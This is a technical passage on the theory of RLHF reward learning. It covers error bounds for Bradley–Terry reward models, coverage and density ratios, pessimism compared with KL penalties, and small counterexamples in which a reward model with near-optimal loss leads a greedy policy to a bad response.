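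A second lemma in both papers extends the result from the n sampled pairs to the comparison distribution. The papers state its bound on the data-weighted reward error as 6e log(N/δ)/n, but the concentration inequality used to prove it applies to quantities between 0 and 1, and a squared gap error can reach 4 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With this and the earlier corrections, the bound becomes about 126 log(N/δ)/n, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. For a class of a million candidates and 100,000 comparisons, the root-mean-square gap error would then be at most about 0.15, with probability at least 95%.

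Real reward models belong to much larger classes. A model the size of InstructGPT's reward model, with six billion parameters stored in 16 bits each, gives log N ≈ 6.7 × 10^10. The corrected bound on the mean squared error would then fall below 1 only after more than 8 trillion comparisons. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* notes that standard covering arguments extend its results to infinite classes. These arguments replace N with the number of reward functions needed to approximate the whole class. That number can be far smaller than the number of parameter settings, but it still has to be shown to be small for the network in question.

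The constant in these lemmas also depends heavily on the assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, the best possible response beats the worst possible one in only 73.1% of comparisons. Annotators will presumably agree far more often than that when a question has one correct answer, and κ is then much smaller than the lemmas' constant.

### Why the reward range matters for fixed data

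A better proof can replace 1/κ² by 1/κ, but no proof can remove the dependence on the reward range. Suppose that 100 annotators compare two responses and all choose the same one. This happens with probability 99.5% if the true gap is 10, and is practically certain if the gap is 20. Any estimate of the gap from these labels will therefore be wrong by at least 5 in one of the two cases.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, turn this observation into an impossibility result. They consider a fixed set of n comparisons among d items with unknown quality scores. If the scores may be arbitrarily large, every estimator has infinite expected squared error in the worst case. For any scores that are not all equal, the better item wins all n comparisons with probability at least 2^−n. When that happens, the data cannot distinguish those scores from the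 same scores multiplied by any positive number, so the estimate's error has no upper bound.

When a single pair is compared n times and n is large, the fitted gap has a standard error of about 1/√(nσ′(Δ*)), where Δ* is the true gap. Reducing this error to 0.5 takes about 20 comparisons for a true gap of 1, 600 for a gap of 5 and 88,000 for a gap of 10. The expected excess log-loss of the fit is about 1/(2n) in each case. Multiplying it by 2/κ, with κ = σ′(Δ*), gives exactly the squared standard error. The factor 1/κ in the direct bound therefore reflects how little information the labels contain about the gap, while the extra 1/κ in the longer route is a weakness of the proof.

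Shah and colleagues also prove upper and lower bounds for scores of limited size. One of their error measures is the mean squared gap error over the compared pairs, which is the data-weighted reward error for a fixed dataset. Both bounds are proportional to d/n, so they settle how the error depends on the number of items and comparisons. They do not settle its dependence on the range. In the Bradley–Terry case the lower bound has a factor of κ and the upper bound a factor of 1/κ², which for gaps up to 5 puts them more than 200,000 times apart, before counting numerical constants. Even the upper bound's factor may be too optimistic, because the probability inequality from which they derive it contains 1/κ⁴. (Their bounds on the individual scores depend further on how the comparisons connect the items.)

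### What adaptive comparisons change

The impossibility result concerns comparisons chosen in advance. A developer who can choose which responses to compare may avoid most of the saturated pairs. Suppose the developer wants to estimate the gap between responses with rewards 0 and 10, and also has responses with rewards 2, 4, 6 and 8. Comparing the two extremes n times gives an estimate with a variance of about 22,000/n. Splitting the n comparisons equally among the five neighbouring pairs and adding up the estimated gaps gives a variance of about 238/n, so the same precision takes about 1/93 as many labels. But the developer needs to know the rewards roughly before choosing the pairs, so the comparisons have to be made in rounds.

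Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, use successive rounds to find a good policy. In online RLHF, annotators compare new responses during training. Earlier analyses of this setting had an exponential dependence on R_max, the largest possible reward gap, which the paper traces to converting probability errors into reward errors. Dividing by σ′ in that conversion enlarges the error most when the second response in each pair comes from a weak policy. Against an opponent with reward 0, responses with rewards 8 and 10 win 99.97% and 99.995% of comparisons, so telling them apart takes a great many labels. Far fewer are needed against an opponent with reward 8, where they win 50% and 88%.

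Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore keeps improving the opponent. In each round, a fixed "sampler" policy supplies the second response while another policy learns to beat it. The learned policy then becomes the sampler for the next round. Even a poor sampler is useful at first: a policy that beats it nearly as often as the best policy would must be better than the sampler by at least some constant amount. After about R_max rounds the sampler is good enough for the central lemma to apply. If a response y is at most 1 better than the sampler's response y′, the lemma states that

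r*(y*) − r*(y) ≤ 20 R_max × [P(y* preferred to y′) − P(y preferred to y′)],

where y* is the best response. The factor is now proportional to the range instead of exponential in it.

The resulting theorem guarantees a policy within ε of the best using a number of comparisons proportional to d R_max⁷/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. Its main version assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features, and an appendix extends it to more general classes. The factor R_max⁷ is still large. If all other factors were equal, it would exceed e^R_max until R_max reached about 21.5. Compared with a bound that grows as e^(2R_max), the new bound would be smaller once R_max exceeded about 6.6.

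This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the theorem does not guarantee accurate reward gaps. The algorithm has to identify bad responses, but it does not have to estimate whether a bad response's reward is 10 or 20 below that of the best one.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues illustrates the problem with weak opponents. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for several rounds, using an existing reward model in place of human annotators. In one version, both responses in each pair came from the latest policy. In the other, one response came from the initial model. After the second round, the two policies had average rewards of −3.35 and −4.09, but they beat the initial model almost equally often, in 87.0% and 86.8% of comparisons, so the win rate against this weak opponent was no longer a useful measure of how good the policy was.

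The full method, SE-POPO, had only a small practical advantage. After three rounds, its win rate on held-out prompts was 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for XPO, an exploration method whose theoretical bound grows exponentially with the reward range. Plain iterative training without an exploration bonus reached 72.4%. The experiments used a simplified version of the objective, and three rounds may be too few to show the difference the theory predicts. The experiments also don't show that existing methods have this exponential dependence at realistic reward ranges.

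### When preferences do not follow Bradley–Terry

Everything so far assumes that a true reward exists. Without one, as noted earlier, the fitted reward depends on which pairs the annotators compared.

Suppose that 55% of annotators prefer A to B, 70% prefer A to C and 80% prefer B to C. Majorities rank A first, B second and C third. Yet no set of scores fits all three percentages, because most annotators prefer A to B, but B does better than A against C. If the dataset contains only comparisons with C, the fitted model scores B above A by 0.54. If all three pairs are equally common, A and B receive the same score. As long as A and B are compared with C equally often, A scores higher than B only if direct comparisons between them are more common than comparisons of either with C.

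These errors are hard to detect from the log-loss. In the dataset without direct comparisons, the scores fit the preferences perfectly, so the excess log-loss is zero. When all three pairs are equally common, the best fit's log-loss is only 0.006 nats higher than that of the true preference probabilities. For comparison, the agreement rate of InstructGPT's labelers left the lowest possible log-loss uncertain by 0.066 nats.

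Misspecification can arise even if every annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose half the annotators see a reward gap of 2 between A and B and the same gap between B and C, while the other half see no difference and choose at random. Then 69.0% prefer A to B, and the same share prefer B to C. A model fitted to these two pairs puts the gap between A and C at 1.60. But only 74.1% of annotators prefer A to C, which corresponds to a gap of 1.05. The indifferent half keeps this preference below 75% however large a gap the other half sees, and no single reward function can reproduce that ceiling.

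Part of the two-sided bound still holds. Let Δ° be the gaps of the scoring function with the lowest expected log-loss in the allowed class. If the average of any two allowed scoring functions is also allowed, the mean of (Δ − Δ°)² is still at most 2/κ times the excess expected log-loss over that best fit. More data will then bring the model's gaps closer to Δ°. Neural networks of a fixed size do not generally satisfy the averaging condition, so even this weaker bound may fail for them. Δ° also depends on the comparison distribution. When data collection is adaptive, that distribution changes as the policy improves, so the best-fitting reward can keep changing even with unlimited labels.

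An alternative is to learn the preference probability for each pair directly, without assuming that it comes from a difference between two scores. The first part of the finite-class lemma covers this case, provided that the class of candidates contains the true preference probabilities, because it bounds errors in probabilities and uses neither the Bradley–Terry formula nor κ. This approach has no reward to maximize, so *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* treats training as a game between two policies, each aiming to win comparisons against the other while staying close to a reference policy. The target is the policy at the game's equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy.

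## Proofs that link average error to the reward of rarely compared responses

Errors on rarely compared responses barely change the average error over the pairs, so a regret bound also requires a limit on how much more common a response can be under the policy than in the data. Some theorists make the learner pessimistic about poorly covered responses, while others rely on the KL penalty to keep the policy close to the data. The two kinds of guarantee differ in how they define the best policy and in how quickly they weaken.

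### How little one wrong reward adds to the loss

Suppose that pairs containing one particular response make up a share ε of the comparison distribution. The model's reward for that response is wrong by δ, and all its other rewards are correct. By the upper bound in the previous section, the excess log-loss is then at most

εδ²/8.

For example, suppose ε is 1 in 5,000 and the model gives the rarely compared response a score of 2, although its true reward is −3. Every other response has a score and a true reward of 0. The bound on the excess log-loss is 0.000625 nats, and the actual excess is 0.00037 nats. Label accuracy falls by 0.018 percentage points, far less than the sampling error of about 0.4 points for an accuracy measured on 10,000 test pairs. Yet a policy that always gives the highest-scoring response loses 3 units of true reward every time, compared with giving any other response.

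### Changing from the data's distribution to the policy's

Let g(y) be any non-negative error, μ(y) the probability of response y in the data and π(y) its probability under the policy. Then

E_π[g] = Σ μ(y) × (π(y)/μ(y)) × g(y) ≤ (largest π/μ) × E_μ[g].

The average error under the policy is at most the largest density ratio times the average error under the data. The same argument works for pairs of responses when g is the squared error in the reward gap.

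Best-of-N sampling has a modest density ratio, because the probability that it returns a given response is at most N times the probability of drawing that response once. If both responses in each pair come from the same model, the overrated response above has a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Best-of-500 sampling then returns it 4.9% of the time, for an average loss of 0.15.

A bound on regret takes one more step. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest average score under the fitted reward. Draw y1 from the best policy π* and y0 from π̂. The regret is the average of Δ*, and the average of Δ is at most 0 because π̂ maximizes the fitted score. So

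regret ≤ E[Δ* − Δ] ≤ √(C × data-weighted reward error),

where C is the largest ratio between the probability of a pair under these two policies and its probability in the data. For gaps up to 1, an excess log-loss of 0.005 nats allows a data-weighted error of 0.051. The regret cannot exceed 1 in that case, so the bound is useless once C reaches about 20.

C also depends on π̂, which nobody knows before fitting the reward. Since π̂ favours responses with high scores, it tends to favour those the model overrates, which may be the ones the data cover worst.

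### Comparisons as a graph

When there are only d items to compare, the pattern of comparisons forms a graph. Each item is a node, and each compared pair is an edge whose weight is that pair's share of the n comparisons. Shah and colleagues describe the graph by its Laplacian, a d × d matrix L. The diagonal entry for an item is the share of comparisons that include it, and the entry for two different items is minus the share that compare them. If u lists the errors in the d scores, then

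uᵀLu = average over the n comparisons of the squared gap error.

This is the data-weighted reward error, and the d/n bound from the previous section applies to it on any connected graph, no matter how unevenly the comparisons are spread. The upper bound on the ordinary squared error, which adds up the squared errors of all d scores, is 1/λ₂ times as large. Here λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of L, which is the smallest value uᵀLu can take when the errors u average 0 and their squares sum to 1. If the graph splits into two parts with no comparisons between them, λ₂ is 0, because shifting every score in one part by the same amount leaves the gap between every compared pair unchanged.

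With 100 items and every pair compared equally often, λ₂ is 0.02. If items are compared only with their neighbours in a chain, λ₂ is 0.00001, so the bound on the squared error is about 2,000 times larger for the same n. A single rarely compared item is also enough to weaken the bound, because λ₂ is at most εd/(d − 1) when one of the d items appears in a share ε of the comparisons. With 100 items and ε = 1/5,000, this limit is 0.0002, a hundredth of the value for equal comparisons.

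Shah and colleagues also prove that the ordinary squared error cannot fall faster than d²/n for any graph. Comparing all pairs equally often achieves this rate, so it is the best design up to a factor that depends on the reward range.

In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in one comparison, so the comparison graph is far from connected. A new response from the policy has no links to this graph, so any guarantee for it has to come from generalization.

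### Linear rewards and the data covariance

Zhu and colleagues analyse the simplest form of generalization. Each response has a known list of d features φ(y), and its reward is θ·φ(y) for an unknown θ of length at most B. Writing x_i for the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison i, they define the data covariance

Σ = (1/n) × (x_1x_1ᵀ + … + x_nx_nᵀ).

If every item has its own feature, Σ is exactly the Laplacian. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

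‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ c √((d + log(1/δ))/(κ²n) + λB²),

where ‖v‖_M means √(vᵀMv), c is a numerical constant and κ is the slope constant. With λ = 0, the left-hand side is the root-mean-square gap error over the n pairs. A positive λ is needed when some combination of features never differs within a pair, since Σ then has no inverse. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, extend this kind of bound to features that the learner has to infer, which adds a term for errors in the inference.

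To pass from θ to a policy, let u be the average features of the policy's responses minus a fixed reference vector v. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in the policy's average reward, measured relative to v, is at most

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ+λI) × √(uᵀ(Σ+λI)^−1u).

The second factor measures coverage. If a feature differs by 1 in a fraction ε of the pairs, independently of the other features, and u contains only that feature, the factor is 1/√ε when λ = 0, or about 71 when ε = 1/5,000. In the example with 100 items, the factor for the gap between two items is about 10 if all pairs are equally common, but 99 for the gap between the two ends of the chain.

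The choice of reference vector v matters because comparisons only provide information about differences between responses. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature never differs, so the data contain no information about its weight. The coverage factor of the first response grows without limit as λ approaches 0 if v is 0, but is at most 1 if v is the other response's feature vector. They recommend setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

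When annotators rank more than two responses, the rankings can be split into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Zhu and colleagues prove that this still gives a bound of the same form, but the sample size n is the number of rankings rather than pairs. Fitting the probability of the whole ranking makes better use of the data in large samples.

### How pessimism changes the guarantee

Let V(π) be a policy's true average reward relative to the reference, V̂(π) its fitted value, and w(π) a bound on |V̂(π) − V(π)| that holds for all policies at once. If the learner picks the policy π̂ with the highest fitted value, its regret relative to the best policy π* is at most w(π*) + w(π̂). This bound is small only if the data cover π̂ well.

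A pessimistic learner picks the policy with the highest V̂(π) − w(π) instead. Then

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − w(π̂) ≥ V̂(π*) − w(π*) ≥ V(π*) − 2w(π*),

so the regret is at most 2w(π*). The width for π̂ has disappeared, and the data only need to cover the best policy. The same argument works if any other policy takes the place of π*. Even if the data cover the best policy badly, the pessimistic learner competes with every policy that they cover well.

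For linear rewards, this gives Zhu and colleagues' guarantee that the regret is at most the product of a constant, the error bound for θ and the coverage factor of π*. They also construct a problem with four responses in which the plain maximum-likelihood fit never reaches low regret, although pessimism does.

No learner can avoid regret that depends on how well the data cover the best policy. Zhu and colleagues prove that, once n is large enough, every learner has a regret of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem where the best policy's coverage factor is at most Λ. The upper bound for pessimism depends on Λ, d and n in the same way. It also contains 1/κ, which the lower bound does not, so the two bounds differ in their dependence on the reward range.

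Pessimism can lose reward when a rarely compared response is the best one. Suppose such a response has a fitted value 1.5 higher than that of a familiar alternative, but its uncertainty is 2 and the alternative's is 0.1. The pessimistic learner chooses the familiar response and loses 1.5 if the fitted values were right. This loss is consistent with the guarantee because w(π*) is then large. More labels can help if the developer chooses the pairs well, and Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the responses whose feature difference has the largest coverage factor.

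### Coverage for general reward classes

Neural networks have no fixed covariance matrix that describes their uncertainty. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) uses the likelihood to describe it instead. The learner keeps every reward function in the class whose log-likelihood is within a chosen distance of the maximum. It then picks the policy with the greatest worst-case advantage over a reference policy across these functions.

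The learner has to subtract the reference policy's reward for the same reason that Zhu and colleagues subtract v. Adding a constant to all rewards leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the comparisons place no useful lower limit on a policy's average reward, but they can limit how far it falls below the reference policy's. The subtraction also guarantees that the chosen policy is at least as good as the reference policy if the set contains the true reward. This is because the reference policy's advantage over itself is 0 under every reward, so the chosen policy's least favourable advantage is at least 0. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the distribution of one of the two compared responses as the reference.

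They define coverage by the largest value, over all candidate rewards r, of

(average amount by which r understates the target policy's advantage over the reference) / (root-mean-square gap error of r on the compared pairs).

The coefficient is 0 if this ratio is never positive. The regret against the target policy is at most a constant times this coefficient times (1/κ)√(log(N/δ)/n), where N measures the size of the reward class.

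With the recommended reference, the coefficient is at most the square root of the largest density ratio, and it can be much smaller. For example, suppose every candidate reward is a constant times the response's length. The target policy's responses are on average 3 units longer than the reference policy's, and the root-mean-square difference in length within the compared pairs is 1. The coefficient is then at most 3, even if the target policy's responses never occur in the data and the density ratio is infinite. For a class that contains every possible reward function, the coefficient equals the square root of the density ratio in the worst case. How small it is for a real network depends on how the network generalizes, which the theorem does not derive.

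### Why the data must cover whole responses

A language model produces a response token by token. Zhan and colleagues prove that data covering each token choice are not enough when annotators compare whole responses, even if the true reward is a sum of rewards for the separate steps.

In a small example, a response has two steps, each either a or b, and annotators only ever compare ab with ba. In one world, each a is worth 1 and each b is worth 0. In the other, the values are reversed. Both compared responses have a total reward of 1 in either world, so annotators split evenly. The best response is aa in the first world and bb in the second. Each step of the best response occurs in half of the data, but no number of comparisons of ab with ba can tell the two worlds apart. Whatever policy the learner chooses, its regret is at least 1 in one of them.

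The general result covers problems where the best policy takes each step at most C times as often as it occurs in the data, with C above 1. In some of these problems, regret stays above a constant multiple of the smaller of C − 1 and 1, however many comparisons the learner has. If C instead limits the ratio for whole responses, the unavoidable regret falls roughly as √((C − 1)/n), where n is the number of comparisons.

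The ratio for a whole response can be very large because it is the product of the ratios at each step. If a policy makes each token of its preferred response 10% more likely than it is in the data, the ratio is 1.1 after one token and almost 14,000 after 100 tokens.

### When a KL penalty makes the plain fit sufficient

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* reaches the opposite conclusion about pessimism: a learner can use the maximum-likelihood reward as it is, provided that policy training includes a KL penalty with weight β. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy π_ref by

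e^(r(y)/β) / (average of e^(r/β) under π_ref).

Both the numerator and the denominator are between 1 and e^(1/β), so no response can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under π_ref. This holds for any fitted reward in the allowed range, however inaccurate, so data that cover π_ref also cover every policy the learner might choose.

The penalty also makes regret depend on the square of the reward error. Let h be the fitted reward minus the true one, and let π_t be the optimal policy for the reward r* + th, as t goes from 0 to 1. When regret includes the KL penalty, it is equal to

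(1/β) × ∫₀¹ t × Var_(π_t)(h) dt.

The variance appears because adding a constant to h changes no policy. Under π_t, it is at most e^(1/β) times the variance under π_ref, which is half the mean squared gap error over pairs of independent responses from π_ref. So

regret ≤ (e^(1/β)/(4β)) × mean squared gap error under π_ref.

The mean squared error falls as 1/n, so the number of comparisons needed for a regret of at most ε grows as 1/ε. In the pessimistic guarantees without a KL penalty, it grows as 1/ε². The theorem in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* also gives a 1/ε rate, but with the larger factor e^(2/β)/β.

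Other penalties keep the policy even closer to π_ref. Wu and colleagues consider f-divergences, which average a convex function f of the ratio ρ = π/π_ref and include KL. One of them adds (ρ − 1)² to the KL term ρ log ρ. Under this mixed penalty, no response can become more than 1 + 1/(2β) times as likely as it is under π_ref. An error in the reward also changes ρ by at most 1/(2β) times the size of the error, while under KL the change is proportional to ρ and can be much larger. By a similar argument, the regret is at most 1/(8β) times the mean squared gap error under π_ref.

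The table lists how many comparisons are enough to guarantee a regret of at most 0.1 with 95% probability. The numbers come from these two bounds, using the corrected constant for the finite-class lemma from the previous section. The calculation assumes that there are a million candidate rewards, including the true one, that their values lie between 0 and 1, and that the pairs of responses are drawn from π_ref.

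| β | Largest increase in a response's probability, KL | Comparisons, KL | Largest increase, mixed penalty | Comparisons, mixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 15,000 | 1.4 times | 2,800 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 times | 81,000 | 1.7 times | 5,500 |
| 0.2 | 148 times | 4.1 million | 3.0 times | 13,800 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 times | 1.2 billion | 5.2 times | 27,600 |

The mixed penalty rules out policies that KL would allow. The two penalties define regret differently, so the mixed penalty does not reach the same goal with less data.

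The difference between the penalties agrees with *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025), which proves that the 1/ε rate requires neither pessimism nor coverage of the best policy when f is strongly convex. The mixed penalty is strongly convex, but KL is not. For KL, the paper obtains this rate with pessimism and proves that the number of comparisons must grow in proportion to a density ratio that measures how poorly the data cover the best policy. With data from π_ref, this ratio is at most e^(1/β) and may be far smaller, so pessimism can still reduce the number of comparisons needed when the penalty is weak. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) extends the pessimistic 1/ε result to forward KL, which measures the divergence in the opposite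 direction.

Wu and colleagues prove their theorems for online training, with algorithms that deliberately explore uncertain responses. They do not prove that the plain fit is enough, and it appears only as a competitive baseline in their simulations. They also warn that a KL-regularized policy can still exploit reward errors when offline data are sparse. This is compatible with the guarantee for the plain fit, which requires more comparisons than sparse data provide.

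### What separates the two positions

A KL penalty protects against an overrated response only if β is large relative to the range of the rewards. If rewards span a range R, the optimal KL-regularized policy multiplies a response's reference probability by at most e^(R/β). The overrated response from the start of this section has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 and a score 2 above all the others. Its probability under the optimal policy is 0.07% for β = 1, 69% for β = 0.2 and over 99.99% for β = 0.1.

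The simulations in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* used six responses and a strong penalty, β = 1. The plain fit had slightly higher regret than methods that explore uncertain responses, but its regret grew at a similar rate. The simulations didn't cover the weaker penalties at which the constants become large.

The two positions also differ in the policy they use as the baseline for regret. Zhu and colleagues compare the learner with the policy that has the highest true reward. The KL guarantee compares it with the policy that has the highest true reward after subtracting the KL penalty, and that policy's true reward may be much lower. If the best response has reference probability p, the regularized optimum can fall short of that response's reward by up to β log(1/p). For p of 1 in 10,000 and β = 0.1, this is 0.92 on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

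Lowering β reduces the shortfall but weakens the guarantee. To bring the shortfall below 0.1 in this example, β must be at most 0.011, which makes e^(1/β) about 10^40. A response's probability can grow by at most the inverse of its reference probability, but that inverse is enormous for most long responses from a language model. The pessimistic guarantee for the same response has a coverage coefficient of at most 100. So the plain fit with a KL penalty is enough for modest improvements on the reference policy, but the proofs do not support using it to find a rare response that is much better.

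Both positions assume that the reward class contains the true reward and that the learner finds the optimal policy for its objective. The KL guarantee also requires the data to cover everything that π_ref produces. This requirement is reasonable if the compared responses come from π_ref, but less so if they come from older models. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* defines this coverage using the frequencies of responses in the dataset, which makes the coverage term infinite whenever a possible response is missing. For language models, the definition only makes sense if it uses the distribution that the responses were sampled from.

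Zhan and colleagues also avoid pessimism without a KL penalty in a setting where annotators compare single steps, judging each by the total reward that the best continuation would give. The learner then takes the step with the highest fitted value. Their guarantee requires that near-ties between the best step and the others are rare, and that one of the two compared steps comes from a distribution covering every possible step. Developers can arrange the second condition when they collect the data, although a language model has a great many possible tokens to cover at each step.

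Pessimism is hard to carry out with neural networks. Zhan and colleagues' method has to search over policies and all plausible rewards at once, and they suggest replacing the limit on the likelihood with a penalty term. Zhu and colleagues regard InstructGPT's KL penalty as a practical substitute for pessimism, since it keeps the policy near the responses that the data cover. In *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) combine a plain maximum-likelihood reward with a KL penalty and start many of the policy's attempts from partial responses in the dataset. They prove that the resulting policy earns nearly as much true reward as any policy the data cover, although their method doesn't construct a set of plausible rewards.

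## Small constructed problems where the loss looks good and the policy is bad

Even with only three possible responses, a reward model can be within 0.0017 nats of the lowest possible log-loss and within 0.05 percentage points of the best possible accuracy, and still give its highest score to a worthless response. Maximum likelihood can produce such a model from one unlucky label, even when the fitted rewards are bounded.

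### One example, every quantity

Suppose response A has a true reward of 1, while B and C each have a true reward of 0. Of every 1,000 comparisons, 999 are between A and B and one is between A and C. A reward model scores A at 1, B at 0 and C at 4. It gets the difference between A and B exactly right, but it scores C 3 points above A when C's true reward is 1 point below A's.

| Quantity | True reward | Model |
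|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 0.5822 nats | 0.5839 nats |
| Excess log-loss | 0 | 0.0017 nats |
| Label accuracy | 73.11% | 73.06% |
| Order agreement | 100% | 99.9% |
| Data-weighted reward error | 0 | 0.016 |
| True reward of the highest-scoring response | 1 | 0 |

On the A–C pair, the excess log-loss is 1.66 nats and accuracy falls by 46 points, but the pair makes up only a thousandth of the data. The greedy policy always chooses C, so its regret is 1, the largest possible in this problem.

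A held-out test would probably miss the error. Even if the developer knew the best possible accuracy, the test would need about 3.7 million pairs for the model's shortfall of 0.046 points to reach two standard errors. With log-loss and a known floor, it would need about 290,000. Comparing the model with a second one that orders A and C correctly would take far fewer, about 19,000, because the two models disagree only on the rare pair. But the developer would already need to have such a model, and the result would depend on the roughly 19 labels for that pair.

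The weak spot can be found from the comparison graph without any labels. The graph's eigenvalue λ₂ is about 0.0015, compared with 1 if all three pairs were equally common, so the bound on the squared error of the scores is almost 670 times as large. This model is close to the worst case, since the squares of its score errors, measured from their mean, sum to 10.7, and the data-weighted reward error is only 0.0015 times that.

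A strong enough KL penalty helps. Suppose the reference policy produces responses in the same proportions as the data: 50% A, 49.95% B and 0.05% C. The optimal policy for each penalty weight β is then as follows.

| β | Probability of C | Average true reward | Average true reward with correct scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.05% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.4% | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 26% | 0.65 | 0.88 |
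| 0.33 | 89% | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | over 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.99 |

As the penalty weakens, the true reward rises to a peak of 0.76 near β = 0.7 and then collapses, a pattern researchers call overoptimization.

### How one label produces the error

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) uses the same three rewards to show how ordinary training leads to such a model. Annotators compare A with B 1,000 times and A with C once. The one annotator who sees C prefers it to A with probability 1 − σ(1) = 0.27. The estimated reward gap goes to infinity for any pair whose labels all agree, so a single label favouring C makes the greedy policy choose C. With probability 0.73 the annotator prefers A, the gap goes to infinity in the other direction, and the greedy policy avoids C.

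Gradient descent raises C's score slowly. Suppose it runs on the full dataset, the 999 comparisons of A with B and the one that C won, with all scores starting at 0 and a step size of 0.1. The gap between A and B comes within 1% of its true value after about 110 steps. At that point C's score is still near 0, roughly halfway between the other two. C overtakes A only after about 6,000 steps and is 3 ahead after about 150,000.

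Stopping early therefore prevents the error in this example. Zhu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why one or two epochs, or passes through the data, work well for real reward models. They prove that after a single gradient step from equal scores, the gap between two responses' scores is proportional to the difference in their wins minus losses, so the score of a response with few comparisons cannot move far. But this also means a good response can score below a worse one that was compared more often. Winning 95 of 100 comparisons gives a net count of 90, while winning 600 of 1,000 gives 200.

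Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses with similar rewards, which avoids saturated pairs but doesn't solve this problem. If a response has its own free score and appears in only one comparison, that score diverges whatever the true reward gap is. With a gap of 0.1, the one label favours the worse response 47.5% of the time.

Theorem 2.2 of *Iterative Data Smoothing* generalizes the example. For every dataset size n above 500, there is a three-response problem in which the excess log-loss of the maximum-likelihood fit exceeds any chosen value with probability at least 0.09. In this problem, each comparison is between A and C with probability 1/n. The dataset contains exactly one such comparison with probability at least 0.36, and C wins it with probability above 0.26, so the probability of both is above 0.09. Corollary 2.3 shows that the greedy policy then has a regret of 1.

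The figure of 0.09 is conservative for the log-loss, which is infinite whenever the dataset has at least one A–C comparison and the same response wins all of them. This happens in about 51% of datasets, with A winning every A–C comparison in 40% and C in 11%. Having more responses that are rare makes a bad policy more likely. If annotators compare A once with each of ten responses like C, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the ten beats A.

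The problem in the theorem changes with the dataset size n, so that A and C are compared about once however large n is. For any fixed comparison distribution that connects the responses, the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the true reward as n grows. With ten comparisons between A and C, C wins a majority only 2.8% of the time.

The infinite log-loss also requires unbounded scores. If the developer clips the gap at 10, the excess log-loss in the first example is only 0.0067 nats, and reaching 1 nat would take a gap of almost 1,400. One rare pair therefore cannot explain a clear rise in a real reward model's test loss, although thousands might. The regret does not depend on the size of the error, because a greedy policy loses the whole reward of 1 whether C leads by 10 or by 0.01.

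With tighter limits on the scores, the outcome depends on the KL penalty. Suppose all scores must lie between 0 and 1, as *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* assumes. The 999 comparisons with B then keep A's score at about 0.9975, and C's score can rise only to 1. A greedy policy still picks C, but with the reference policy above, a KL-regularized policy picks C only 0.13% of the time even at β = 0.01, because C's lead is small relative to β. The counterexample is therefore compatible with the guarantee for the plain fit.

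### A four-response problem with bounded rewards

Zhu and colleagues published a related counterexample in 2023, in their paper on linear rewards. The greedy policy fails by a wide margin even though the problem includes limits on the reward. The reward is again θ·φ, with three features per response, and θ must have norm at most 2 and entries that sum to 0. The true θ is (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The third feature is 0 for every response, so the third entry of θ only makes the sum 0.

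| Response | Features φ | True reward | Fitted reward after the unlucky label |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| a2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 |
| a3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Annotators make n − 1 comparisons of a1 with a2. These two responses differ only in the second feature, so the comparisons give a good estimate of the second entry of θ. Only one comparison, between a2 and a3, gives information about the first entry. The worse response, a2, wins it with probability 0.27. When it does, maximum likelihood raises the first entry as far as the length limit allows, to about 1.36 for large n, although the true value is −1. This overrates both responses that have the first feature, so the greedy policy picks a1 instead of a4 and has a regret of 1.

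The expected regret thus tends to about 0.27 as n grows. Theorem 3.9 gives a lower bound of 0.1 for every n above 1. The published proof relies on n > 500, but the bound also holds for smaller n. The wrong first entry adds only about 0.64/n to the excess log-loss and 5.6/n to the data-weighted reward error. With a million comparisons, it adds less than a millionth of a nat to the excess log-loss, but the regret after an unlucky label is still 1.

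Pessimism works here because the best response, a4, does not have the poorly covered feature. The coverage factor is √n for a2 and close to 1 for a4. Since the error bound for θ shrinks as 1/√n, the deduction from a2's fitted reward stays constant as n grows, while the deduction from a4's shrinks to zero.

After the unlucky label, a valid lower bound must subtract at least 2.36 from a2's fitted reward, since its true reward is that much lower. The smallest valid deduction lowers a4's fitted reward by 2.36/√n, so a4's lower bound rises above a3's, which is 0, once n exceeds about 560. With fewer comparisons, the pessimistic learner picks a3 and loses only 0.1 in reward. The theorem guarantees that the learner's regret falls as 1/√n with high probability.

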